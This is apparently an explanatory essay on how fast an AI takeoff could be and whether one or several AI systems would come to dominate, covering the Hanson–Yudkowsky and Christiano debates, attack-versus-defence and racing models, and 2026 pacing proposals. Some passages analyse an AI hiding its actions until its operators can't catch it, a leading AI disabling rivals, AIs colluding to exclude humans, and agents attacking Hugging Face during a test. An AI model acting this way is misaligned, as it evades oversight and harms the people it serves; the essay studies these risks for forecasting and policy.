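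The simulations don't show how likely dominance is, because the share that end in dominance depends on the ranges Sytsma chose. With wide ranges, they mainly show that both outcomes are possible. The model also assumes that AGI works reliably and never escapes human control, and that its owners don't misuse it. These large assumptions matter less for comparing the economic mechanisms than they would for a forecast. The model describes whole economies, so it can't show whether one company's lead over another in the same country would grow.

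### Mistakes about leads

If AI makes research ten times as fast, a developer whose rival is still six months behind by the clock after the speed-up is five years ahead in terms of today's progress. But if the six-month lead was measured before the speed-up and both developers speed up together, the leader is still only six months ahead in those terms. The mistake Kokotajlo found, which is still easy to make, is to multiply the earlier lead by ten anyway. Readers can catch it by asking when the lead was measured and how fast the rival has progressed since.

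Release dates are also an unreliable measure of a research lead, though people use them as one. A developer that releases its models quickly looks stronger than one that tests them for months, and a delay for legal or commercial reasons looks like a technical failure. The date a training run ended is a better basis for comparison, when it's available. If two developers change places every time one of them releases a model, the ranking probably reflects release schedules more than research.

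## Judging whether several systems stay in contention

A rival can begin its takeoff early enough to pass Bostrom's test and still drop out of contention before the end. It has a better chance of keeping up if it can use the leader's improvements. Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was largely about whether rivals would be able to use them.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sharing

Yudkowsky thought that one AI system could pull away from everyone else within weeks. Hanson calls this a "local" intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016) quotes Hanson's description of how it would begin. A single AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, would find a big innovation in the AI's software architecture.

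In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that the rest of the world wouldn't catch up by copying, because AIs would find it hard to trade what they learn. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, they are in effect thinking in different languages, even if they run the same code. Trading would be harder still for AIs with different designs. An AI could also change its own program much more easily than it could adapt the change to somebody else's program and sell it. So each AI would keep the compounding gains from its own improvements. AIs that understood AI research could trade insights, but Yudkowsky doubted that many of them would exist before a takeoff began.

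Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually come in a wide variety of styles at first and then converge on one. He argued that visionaries prefer incompatible designs, while commercial developers try much harder to follow standards and share parts. In his view, an AI's ability comes mostly from its "content", the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it has, and much less from its "architecture", the overall design. If developers share most of the content, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but one project could hardly pull far ahead of the others.

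Hanson thought the disagreement was about how powerful architectural insights are and how quickly a project can find them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, and so would a thousand improvements of 1.4% each. A project that kept five of the twenty insights to itself would be 32 times as effective as its rivals, but keeping five of the thousand small improvements secret would put it only 7% ahead. To get a 32-fold advantage from small improvements, it would have to keep 250 of them secret, which is much harder.

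(Hanson thought that even a factor of a million would be nowhere near enough for an unnoticed team to take over the world.)

### Christiano on slightly worse AI

Paul Christiano took up the gradual side of the argument in 2018, for a different reason. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the idea. If somebody can build an impressive machine, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and a slightly worse version of something very useful is still useful. So before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, and people will already be using it. If that's right, a project slightly behind the leader has an AI that is nearly as good for research, and the leader is unlikely to find a huge gain that everyone else has overlooked. (Christiano still gave a fast takeoff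 a probability of about a third.)

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but thought it might not matter, because an AI with 95% of the technology could have less than 10% of the effect. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also argued that an AI that can hide only 95% of what it does has reason to wait, because its operators would catch it if it acted, while one that can hide everything has reason to act. A weaker AI might also be able to drive a car or design a vaccine without changing the economy much, in his view, because regulators would delay its use.

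The post on Astral Codex Ten illustrates such a threshold with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal. When it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the rate of improvement is the same. Even on this smooth trend, a rival six months behind would be at about 115 when the leader reaches 200, and would be useless for anything that required an IQ of 150.

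Yudkowsky's favourite example was the step from chimpanzees to humans, which have broadly similar brains but different effects on the world. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily leave easy improvements unmade, whereas AI companies are trying to make their products useful and would have made those improvements early. This seems a good reply about products, but it is less convincing for abilities that nobody is trying to measure, or that developers discover only after training.

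Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average but explodes at 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk by a factor of 22,000 and the second has grown by about as much. After only ten generations, the two differ by about 2%. A chain reaction goes through 10,000 generations almost instantly, but a generation of AI models currently takes months. Two AI projects on either side of such a threshold would therefore stay close for a long time, unless their generations became very short.

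### How the predictions compare with deep learning

Hanson was wrong about where an AI's knowledge would come from. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. He also admired Cyc, a project whose staff write common-sense facts into a database by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that Cyc's makers say it has 25 million axioms, but today's leading models learned mostly from ordinary text, without such a database. One commenter on the post thinks Hanson's model implied that deep learning couldn't work. That may be slightly unfair, because Hanson also said an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what people already know, and training on the internet is one way to do that.

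Yudkowsky was also wrong about the method. When someone suggested neural networks, he answered "emphatically not", and he criticized people who hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. But he was right that the leading systems would be general. In *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) name large general-purpose models from seven developers and describe such models as the dominant product line, although they would prefer communities of models working together.

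Hanson's view of sharing has held up better. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, so an improvement to one often works in another. Developers adapt each other's open-weight models, and models with quite different parameters can exchange ideas in plain English, which avoids much of the apple problem. Several companies now have AIs that can do AI research, and no takeoff has begun, a situation Yudkowsky thought unlikely. But the leading developers share less, and they keep secret the training details that a rival would need most.

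Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, still puts the probability of a sudden takeover by one AI well below 1%. He argues that very large jumps in technology are rare, as are technologies that improve many abilities at once and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long, so all three together should be much rarer. This argument is reasonable for technology in general but weaker for AI, because a new model normally improves many abilities at once. Hanson's figure is also low partly because the full scenario requires the AI's goals to change radically without its owners noticing.

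Christiano's forecast fits the past few years best. AI that helped researchers a little came before AI that helped them a lot, and METR estimates that Anthropic has nearly doubled its pace, which falls between the two. In the 2021 chat, Christiano also expected fewer sudden jumps once people invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. Some jumps still happened after that investment, such as Claude Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability, though an open-weight model caught up within months.

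None of this refutes Yudkowsky's main forecast, since he also expects steady growth until a sudden catastrophe. But he suggested that mediocre self-improvement might come only a month, or even an hour, before great self-improvement. AI has now been noticeably speeding up AI research for about a year, so that suggestion looks wrong. Christiano's test, which depends on how fast the world economy doubles, hasn't been passed or failed yet.

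Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one thing to bet on. Yudkowsky thought it slightly more likely than Christiano did that AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by about 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky a little, though mathematics medals are only loosely related to the length of takeoff.

### Drexler's takeoff without a dominant agent

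A fast takeoff may not need a single AI that improves itself, although both debates can give that impression. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler objected to treating superintelligence as a single mind that pursues goals. He proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. A later retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, describes general intelligence as a property of a flexible system of services, which can also do AI research.

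Suppose one service proposes changes to AI models, another writes the code, a third runs the experiments and a fourth checks the results. Each stops when its task is done, and no service needs a long-term plan or could do the research alone. If the changes improve all four services, the next round of research goes faster. This is recursive self-improvement, and it can go as fast as it would inside a single agent, because the speed depends on how long each round takes and how much it improves the services.

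In 2008 Yudkowsky compared a world of narrow AI specialists to a world economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers. He thought that anything able to replace a person in biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. The general models of 2026 support this view, since four seemingly separate services are now often one trained model with four sets of instructions.

That weakens Drexler's picture of separate specialists more than it weakens the idea of a takeoff without a dominant agent. Who controls the services matters more. The takeoff could be both fast and multipolar if any project can rent all four, but if one company keeps them to itself, it could be the only decision-maker, however many services it has.

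### What the lag argument leaves out

Even a large lead doesn't remove a rival unless the leader can do something with it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have tried to model this in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They assume that the first advanced AI wants to disable the others, and that it succeeds if

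attack time < lag + defence time

Attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack after its takeoff, and defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself after its own takeoff. Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10. A rival that takes off 15 days after the leader has its defence ready on day 25 and survives, but one that takes off 60 days after the leader would need until day 70, so it loses.

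Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also use ranges in their calculations. In one example, the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack 30 and a defence three, with moderate uncertainty about each. The leader has about a 0.3% chance of ending up alone. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of six, the leader is almost certain to end up alone.

Whether attack or defence is quicker may depend on each side's resources. If the defender's software has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the defender will have fixed the flaw the attacker found only one time in ten. If the defender can find and fix nine, it stops nine attacks in ten. So attackers may do well when both sides have few resources, but defenders may do better when both have many.

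The leader may also decide not to attack. Say it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 20. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. If retaliation or lost trade reduced the value of a failed attack to −100, the chance would have to be above 80%. But if failure were no worse than peace, any chance of success would make attacking worthwhile.

An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead should be more cautious too. With an attack time of 30 days, a defence time of 20 and a lag of 15, only the leader's attack would succeed. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower would therefore have only a 50% chance of succeeding. Secrecy about unreleased models could therefore discourage an attack, even though it hides the size of the lead.

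More rivals make it harder for the leader to be the sole winner, since it has to defeat every one of them. A leader with an 80% chance of defeating each of five rivals has a 33% chance of defeating all five if the outcomes are independent. They might not be independent, because five rivals that rely on the same security software could all fall to the same flaw.

In the basic model, the length of takeoff makes no difference. This result depends on two strong assumptions, that takeoff takes equally long for everyone and that a finished defence stops any attack. Under these assumptions, a leader whose software is 12 times as efficient as its rival's is no more dangerous than one whose software is 1.3 times as efficient, which is hard to believe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a later version could make the chance of success depend on each side's resources, in which case the length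 of takeoff would matter.

Arguments that a single AI will win also assume that the AIs won't bargain, because each has reason to misrepresent its strength and the weaker one can't trust the stronger one not to demand more after the first concession. But if trade were valuable enough, the leader might keep an agreement, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

### How the number of teams affects caution

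Competition between several projects could also affect how carefully each one works. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build AI wins, and each team can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can raise the risk of disaster.

In the model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI turns out safe. The team with the highest capability minus caution wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity as defined in *AI race*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

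The arithmetic is simplest if all the teams know one another's capabilities. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the second team's is 0.5, and *e* is 0.5. The leader can set its caution as high as 0.8 and still win. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own caution below 0.4, which would also put its expected payoff below 0.4. If it lets the leader win, it gets an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.4, so it has no reason to reduce its caution. In general, the leader can set its caution as high as the gap in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

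| Capabilities | Gap between the top two | Leader's caution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

Adding a weak third team doesn't change the risk, but adding a strong one triples it, even though that team doesn't win the race. More teams usually means a smaller gap between the best two. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, that gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Less enmity (*e*) lowers the risk. In the last row of the table, an *e* of 0.2 would let the leader be fully cautious.

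This is a problem for anyone who wants several evenly matched projects as a safeguard, because the even match makes the race dangerous. However, the model assumes that the first AI decides everything. A team that could still compete after coming second would have less reason to cut corners, so the model probably exaggerates the danger if the many-systems claim is true.

The effect of information is less clear. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know their own capabilities, or everyone's, than when they know nothing. But *Information in risky technology races* suggests that public knowledge of capabilities helps in the early, uncertain stages of development. It also warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own.

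### Whether several systems stay several

Suppose several projects do get through takeoff with comparable power. They could still become fewer, or stop acting independently.

Hanson suggested in 2008 that projects worried about losing a race could merge, share information or buy shares in each other. In the racing model, this would reduce enmity and let the leader be more careful. But it would also make the projects less independent. If three companies each owned a third of the other two, their owners would have little reason to let any of them restrain the others.

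Theft, by contrast, narrows the gap, at least at first. A rival six months behind that steals the leader's model weights has the leader's current model that same day. But it still needs chips to run the model. If it has half as many as the leader, it can run half as many AI researchers and experiments, so it will make roughly half as much progress each month and immediately start to fall behind again. One theft could therefore keep a rival in contention through a short takeoff, but in a long one the rival would need more chips or more thefts.

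Models that rivals have stolen or downloaded may also share aims. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several superintelligences would probably be safer than one, partly because of a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10% chance of having values aligned with humanity's. A single AI would then probably be misaligned, while about 10% of a large population would be aligned. The argument works only if the AIs' values are independent. If a hundred projects all adapt the same open-weight model, most of them may inherit the same values, and the population is nearly as much of a gamble as a single AI. AIs with the same unwanted aims could also find it easy to act together against their separate owners.

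Even AIs with different aims might agree to cooperate. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expresses the hope that a variety of AIs would check and balance one another, as the US constitution intends the branches of government to do. *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, a response to the book, discusses the worry that AIs might cooperate better with each other than with people. Yudkowsky raised this worry in 2008, when he argued that AIs could inspect each other's source code and would easily agree to cut slow, defenceless humans out of their legal system. The outcome would then be multipolar among the AIs, but people would have no power.

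Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that attacking humans would put those institutions at risk. His argument depends on how closely the AIs' rights are tied to ours. Human governments have often taken property from one group while protecting everyone else's, so AIs might be able to do the same to humans. But an AI that helped them do it would have to consider whether the weakest AI would be the next to lose its property.

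Finally, competition can remove the slower systems without any attack or agreement. Suppose ten systems start with equal resources. Nine grow by 15% a month, and one, which spends less on safety checks or on its human owners, grows by 20%. After a year the faster one's share of the total has risen from 10% to about 16%, which hardly looks alarming, but after five years it has 59%. If the others copied its methods, the balance would last, but all ten would be spending less on safety and on their owners.

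### Reading too much into the number of projects

A large number of projects isn't evidence that takeoff will be slow. If ten projects share their advances and all double their software efficiency every month, each becomes 4,096 times as efficient in a year, and none gets ahead. Hanson thought the economy might double in a week to a month after machine intelligence arrived, with many competitors throughout. A forecaster can see that the number of projects and the length of takeoff are separate questions by supposing that every project suddenly works ten times as fast, which would make takeoff much shorter without changing the number of projects.

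A short takeoff can turn a one-month lag into a huge gap, so people who infer from a balanced start that the balance will last may be wrong. Anyone who forecasts a lasting balance should identify something that closes gaps, such as published research or trade in AI services, and explain why it would speed up along with the AI. Similar scores among this year's leading models are evidence only of a balanced start.

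## Accounting for slow institutions outside the laboratory

A project can automate its own approvals, but it can't hurry the company that builds its power lines or make hospitals buy its products. Institutions outside the laboratory play three roles, and they slow different things:

| Role | What it slows | How soon it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of chips, electricity and money | The growth of AI's capabilities inside companies | Usually after a year or more, though money can dry up faster |
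| Users, such as businesses and hospitals | Mainly AI's effects on the world | Over years or decades |
| Authorities that can restrict research or releases | Either, depending on the rule | At once if they already have the power, otherwise after the months or years it takes to pass a law |

People call all of these "bottlenecks", which makes it easy to answer a claim about laboratories with evidence about hospitals.

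### Chips, electricity and money

A shortage of chips or electricity slows research directly, because researchers need both for training and experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that the largest training runs could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other inputs. Training compute had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach those limits in about six years. Even with unlimited power, developers could run short of chips or data, or lose too much time moving data around the hardware.

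Forethought assumed that better algorithms would add another 1,000-fold over the decade. Together, the two would equal a ten-million-fold increase in computing power, or about fivefold a year, down from at least tenfold a year until then. So even people who expect an intelligence explosion think limited supply will slow the growth of one of its main inputs.

Chip supply matters much less if takeoff is short. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If shortages cut that to 1.5-fold, the world would have about eight times as many chips after five years instead of nearly 400 times as many. But over a six-week takeoff, the stock would grow by 5% instead of 15%. A company in a short takeoff has to rely on the chips it already has, and whether those are enough depends on the unsettled dispute about experiment compute.

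Investors can react faster than chip factories, but they currently mostly push companies to speed up. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* had raised the question of how investors eager for profits would respond to a slowdown.

Money may also explain more of the recent acceleration than METR thinks. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, mentions sceptics who point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also buy chips for experiments. If those experiments caused much of the acceleration, chip suppliers have more control over the pace of progress than METR's estimate of AI's contribution suggests.

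### Slow adoption as a limit on effects

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. (They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they don't mean that the effects will be small.) They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limits:

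- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns those methods into products.
- Adoption is the decision by a person or organization to use a product.
- Diffusion is the spread of that use through the economy.

Past technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do the same. They describe this as their median forecast and don't attach probabilities to it. They also reject fast takeoff altogether, but that claim needs a separate argument about invention, because slow adoption doesn't imply slow research.

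By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were saying more about capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed at which society changes will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They criticize both people who assume superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

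Medicine is the main example. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test. AI that makes discovery ten times as fast cuts the total from ten years to 6.4. If regulators then accepted enough computer simulation to halve the testing time, the total would fall to 3.4 years. So a forecaster who puts the adoption delay at six years is also predicting that nobody will reform drug testing.

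Slow adoption does slow research inside the laboratory, by reducing the company's revenue. If customers pay for half of a company's chips and spend 40% less than it planned, it can afford 20% fewer chips. Its research would then go about 10% slower, by Greenblatt's rough rule that the pace of research rises with the amount of computing raised to the power of 0.45. That slowdown matters, but it is far too small to prevent a takeoff.

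A developer is the first to use its own models, so the usual delays hardly apply to this internal adoption, which matters most for takeoff.

### Institutions built for slower change

Forethought also considers institutions slow, and finds this alarming. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Forethought estimates that if current trends continued until AI's total research effort matched the human total, AI's effort would grow at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, if AI did 1% as much research as people do today, it would do 25% as much after one year and more than six times as much after two. Forethought therefore thinks advanced AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

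Forethought illustrates this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. In this scenario, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy later wrote of the real crisis that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

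If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But people and their institutions wouldn't speed up as much as the technology. Forethought compares this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

AI advisers could help with some of the decisions, but Forethought argues that others have to be made before the explosion begins. An agreement to share power after human-level AI, for instance, is feasible only before then. Forethought's other proposals include spreading data centres and chip supply chains across democratic countries, building AI tools for negotiation and collective decisions, removing rules that make it hard for governments to use advanced AI, and starting work on the legal status of digital beings. Institutions take a long time to do any of these, so the work needs to start early.

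### How both sides can be right

Research can accelerate inside a company before the public has anything to adopt. Ball predicted in February 2026 that AI research would be automated almost entirely out of public view. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball's cautious case was a noticeably better model every one or two months. In the most extreme case, superintelligence would arrive within a few months to a couple of years after automation began in earnest.

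Suppose a company's AI goes from human level to far beyond it in six months and designs a drug in the seventh. If trials still take six years, patients won't get the drug until years after the takeoff has ended. Forethought would then be right that AI capabilities can improve rapidly, and Kapoor and Narayanan would still be right that adoption is slow.

They would still disagree about whether those six months are possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In the first results from their CRUX evaluations, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents had produced. This fits Anthropic's experiment from April 2026, in which Claude agents did far better than people, but only after humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. But AI research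 may suit these systems better than most sciences, since a lab can often score a new training method automatically. So the rejected papers are better evidence that people still have to set the direction than that the whole research loop will stay slow.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against uses that need nobody's consent, such as cyberattacks. Slow customers would limit a leader's power for years if it came mainly from selling products, but if it came from hacking, the delay that mattered would be how long defenders take to fix their systems. This is one reason Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the harm when other defences fail.

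### What authorities can see and restrict

Unlike slow customers, authorities can stop research inside a company, but they first need the legal power to do so and some idea of what is happening. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. If a legislature takes 18 months to pass a law and AI progresses at twice its normal pace, the law takes effect after three years' worth of progress. At ten times the normal pace, that becomes 15 years' worth.

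*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that governments might not recognize new threats in time if automated research speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 Ball noted that no specific law restricted what American frontier labs could do with AI systems produced by self-improvement. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), President Trump has since chosen a voluntary partnership in which intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. Screening could keep a dangerous model away from the public, but it would do little to slow a takeoff, because the developer can use the model for research in the meantime.

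RAND's October 2026 study of the subject describes how little outsiders know. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, although no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Nobody in the industry, from the labs to the main hardware vendors, reports systematically on:

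- the share of research that AI does
- the computing power that goes to experiments directed by AI
- how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI had

These are nearly the figures needed to estimate how strong the feedback is. Suppose two labs both report that AI writes 90% of their code. If AI came up with half of the first lab's useful ideas and almost none of the second's, the first is much closer to running without people, but outsiders couldn't tell. Sarma and colleagues also treat internal research agents as a present security risk, because someone who compromised one could subtly influence later models. They recommend policies that would work reasonably well whether self-improvement is fast or slow.

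Georgetown University's CSET had reached a similar view in January 2026. It found that the available evidence depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, and that the new transparency laws didn't focus on the automation of AI research.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets out the Institute for Progress's more detailed proposals, which include public reporting by companies, legal protection for whistleblowers and technology for checking compliance between parties who distrust each other. Each measure is meant to be worth having even if automated research turns out to be unimportant. Governments would set thresholds in advance in case research became dangerous, and companies that crossed one would have reason to move staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain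 that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

### The 2026 call to slow down

The idea had support inside the companies before any chief executive published a plan. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed a letter supporting an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

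*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called for slower growth in capabilities so that safety work could keep up. It argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. It also cited an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test, which Amodei took as a warning of what more capable agents might do. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, without halting training or technical progress.

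The plan has three steps: each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* reports that Amodei listed several levels of international agreement, from a ban on clearly dangerous uses to a broad pause, and thought a pause was unlikely soon because countries could cheat.

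Other leaders supported the call, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to admit evaluators and didn't think companies had to wait for an exemption from competition law. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would delay the effects of AI but still allow laboratories to speed up their research.

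The American and Chinese governments, which matter most, were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". But their positions were not entirely fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says a later White House accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, and praises American moves towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

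Critics also distrusted the company proposing pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that unrestrained competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when the leading company suggested it. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued that costly rules would keep newcomers out. If that's right, pacing could both slow takeoff and reduce the number of projects.

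### Anthropic's waiting period and other limits

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several limits that Anthropic had imposed on itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

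A waiting period matters more as development gets faster. The table shows the longest that each cycle could become if researchers needed the newest model before they could begin the next one:

| Days per cycle without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 104 | 150 | 180 |
| 30 | 44 | 90 | 120 |
| 10 | 24 | 70 | 100 |

If a research cycle takes 90 days, Anthropic's present rule would slow research by at most 13%, while a 90-day wait would halve the pace. With a ten-day cycle, a 90-day wait would cut the pace to a tenth. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep using older models and, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, Anthropic exempts safety work. A wait also sets a minimum time between generations, which rules out a singularity by Ord's proof, but it doesn't limit how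 much each generation can improve on the last.

Anthropic's research was accelerating when Amodei called for a slowdown, and METR's findings two months later made the call seem insincere to some people. METR's assessment ended in October, before the training delay began in November, so the findings aren't evidence that the new limits failed. They do show how much acceleration a limit has to offset. At twice the normal pace, Anthropic loses 12 weeks' worth of normal progress in a six-week delay, then gains that much on a company working at the normal pace over the next 12 weeks.

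Competitors have taken fewer steps. OpenAI paused training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before the model's limited release, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold in September. Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### A slowdown by one project, one country or everyone

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Imagine two American projects, A and B, one month apart, and a Chinese project, C, nine months behind A. The table shows where they stand after a year if some of them work at half pace. It measures progress in months of normal work beyond C's starting point.

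| Who slows down | A | B | C | Progress lost at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 21 | 20 | 12 | None |
| A only | 15 | 20 | 12 | 1 month's worth |
| Both American projects | 15 | 14 | 12 | 6 months' worth |
| All three | 15 | 14 | 6 | 6 months' worth |

If only A slows down, takeoff starts about a month later, because B was only about a month behind. The number of projects stays the same, but A is now five months behind B and might drop out of contention in a short takeoff, which would remove the most cautious competitor. A might still accept this if it expected its example, or its published safety methods, to change how B behaves.

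If the United States slows down alone, the frontier loses six months of progress and C closes most of the gap. More systems are then in contention, at least until C takes the lead, which it would do after 18 months. Any time gained by slowing down shortens the lead by the same amount, so a country six to 12 months ahead can't gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants unless its rival slows down too. Amodei's plan therefore keeps export controls on chips, which limit C's supplies and would work best if takeoff is still years away.

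If all three slow down, none of them falls behind the others. But their clock-time leads over developers outside the agreement shrink, including C's. Those developers could catch up, unless they depend on copying the leaders' advances and so slow down too.

A pause before takeoff delays its start without changing its speed, but a wait between generations of AI systems makes takeoff itself longer. If takeoff needs ten generations of 30 days each, it lasts 300 days, but adding a 60-day wait to each generation could extend it to 900. A rival nine months behind would start near the end of the shorter takeoff but less than a third of the way through the longer one.

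A joint slowdown depends on each side being able to check that the other is complying. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries and then decide in each period whether to comply, race openly or cheat. A state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is complying. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that mainly wants to build AGI first will be deterred only if it expects to be caught.

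That deterrent weakens as human-level AI approaches. If cheating gains a state 10 units of benefit and punishment takes away 1 unit a month, the threat of punishment deters cheating with 24 months left but not with six. RAND therefore recommends agreements that tie a state's position after human-level AI to how it behaved beforehand. It also recommends registries of computing power, licences and inspections of data centres, and ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. Rivals would have to build most of this while they still thought human-level AI was a long way off.

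### Misreading adoption and announcements

People who expect little from AI often mistake slow adoption for slow research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan mention that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. That resistance is good evidence of how long it can take for a useful technology to be allowed, but not of how fast the software improved. Evidence about research has to come from organizations that build AI, such as how long they take to get from an idea to a trusted result. A forecast of slow takeoff that cites only evidence about customers is probably a forecast that AI's effects will be slow.

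The reverse mistake is to treat an announced limit as one that is in force. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026) that labs were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Before lowering a forecast, one should find out which activity the limit covers, when it began, who can lift it and who checks compliance. A pause in releases doesn't limit research. Anthropic's 14-day wait does cover the use of new models in research, but the company can change it.
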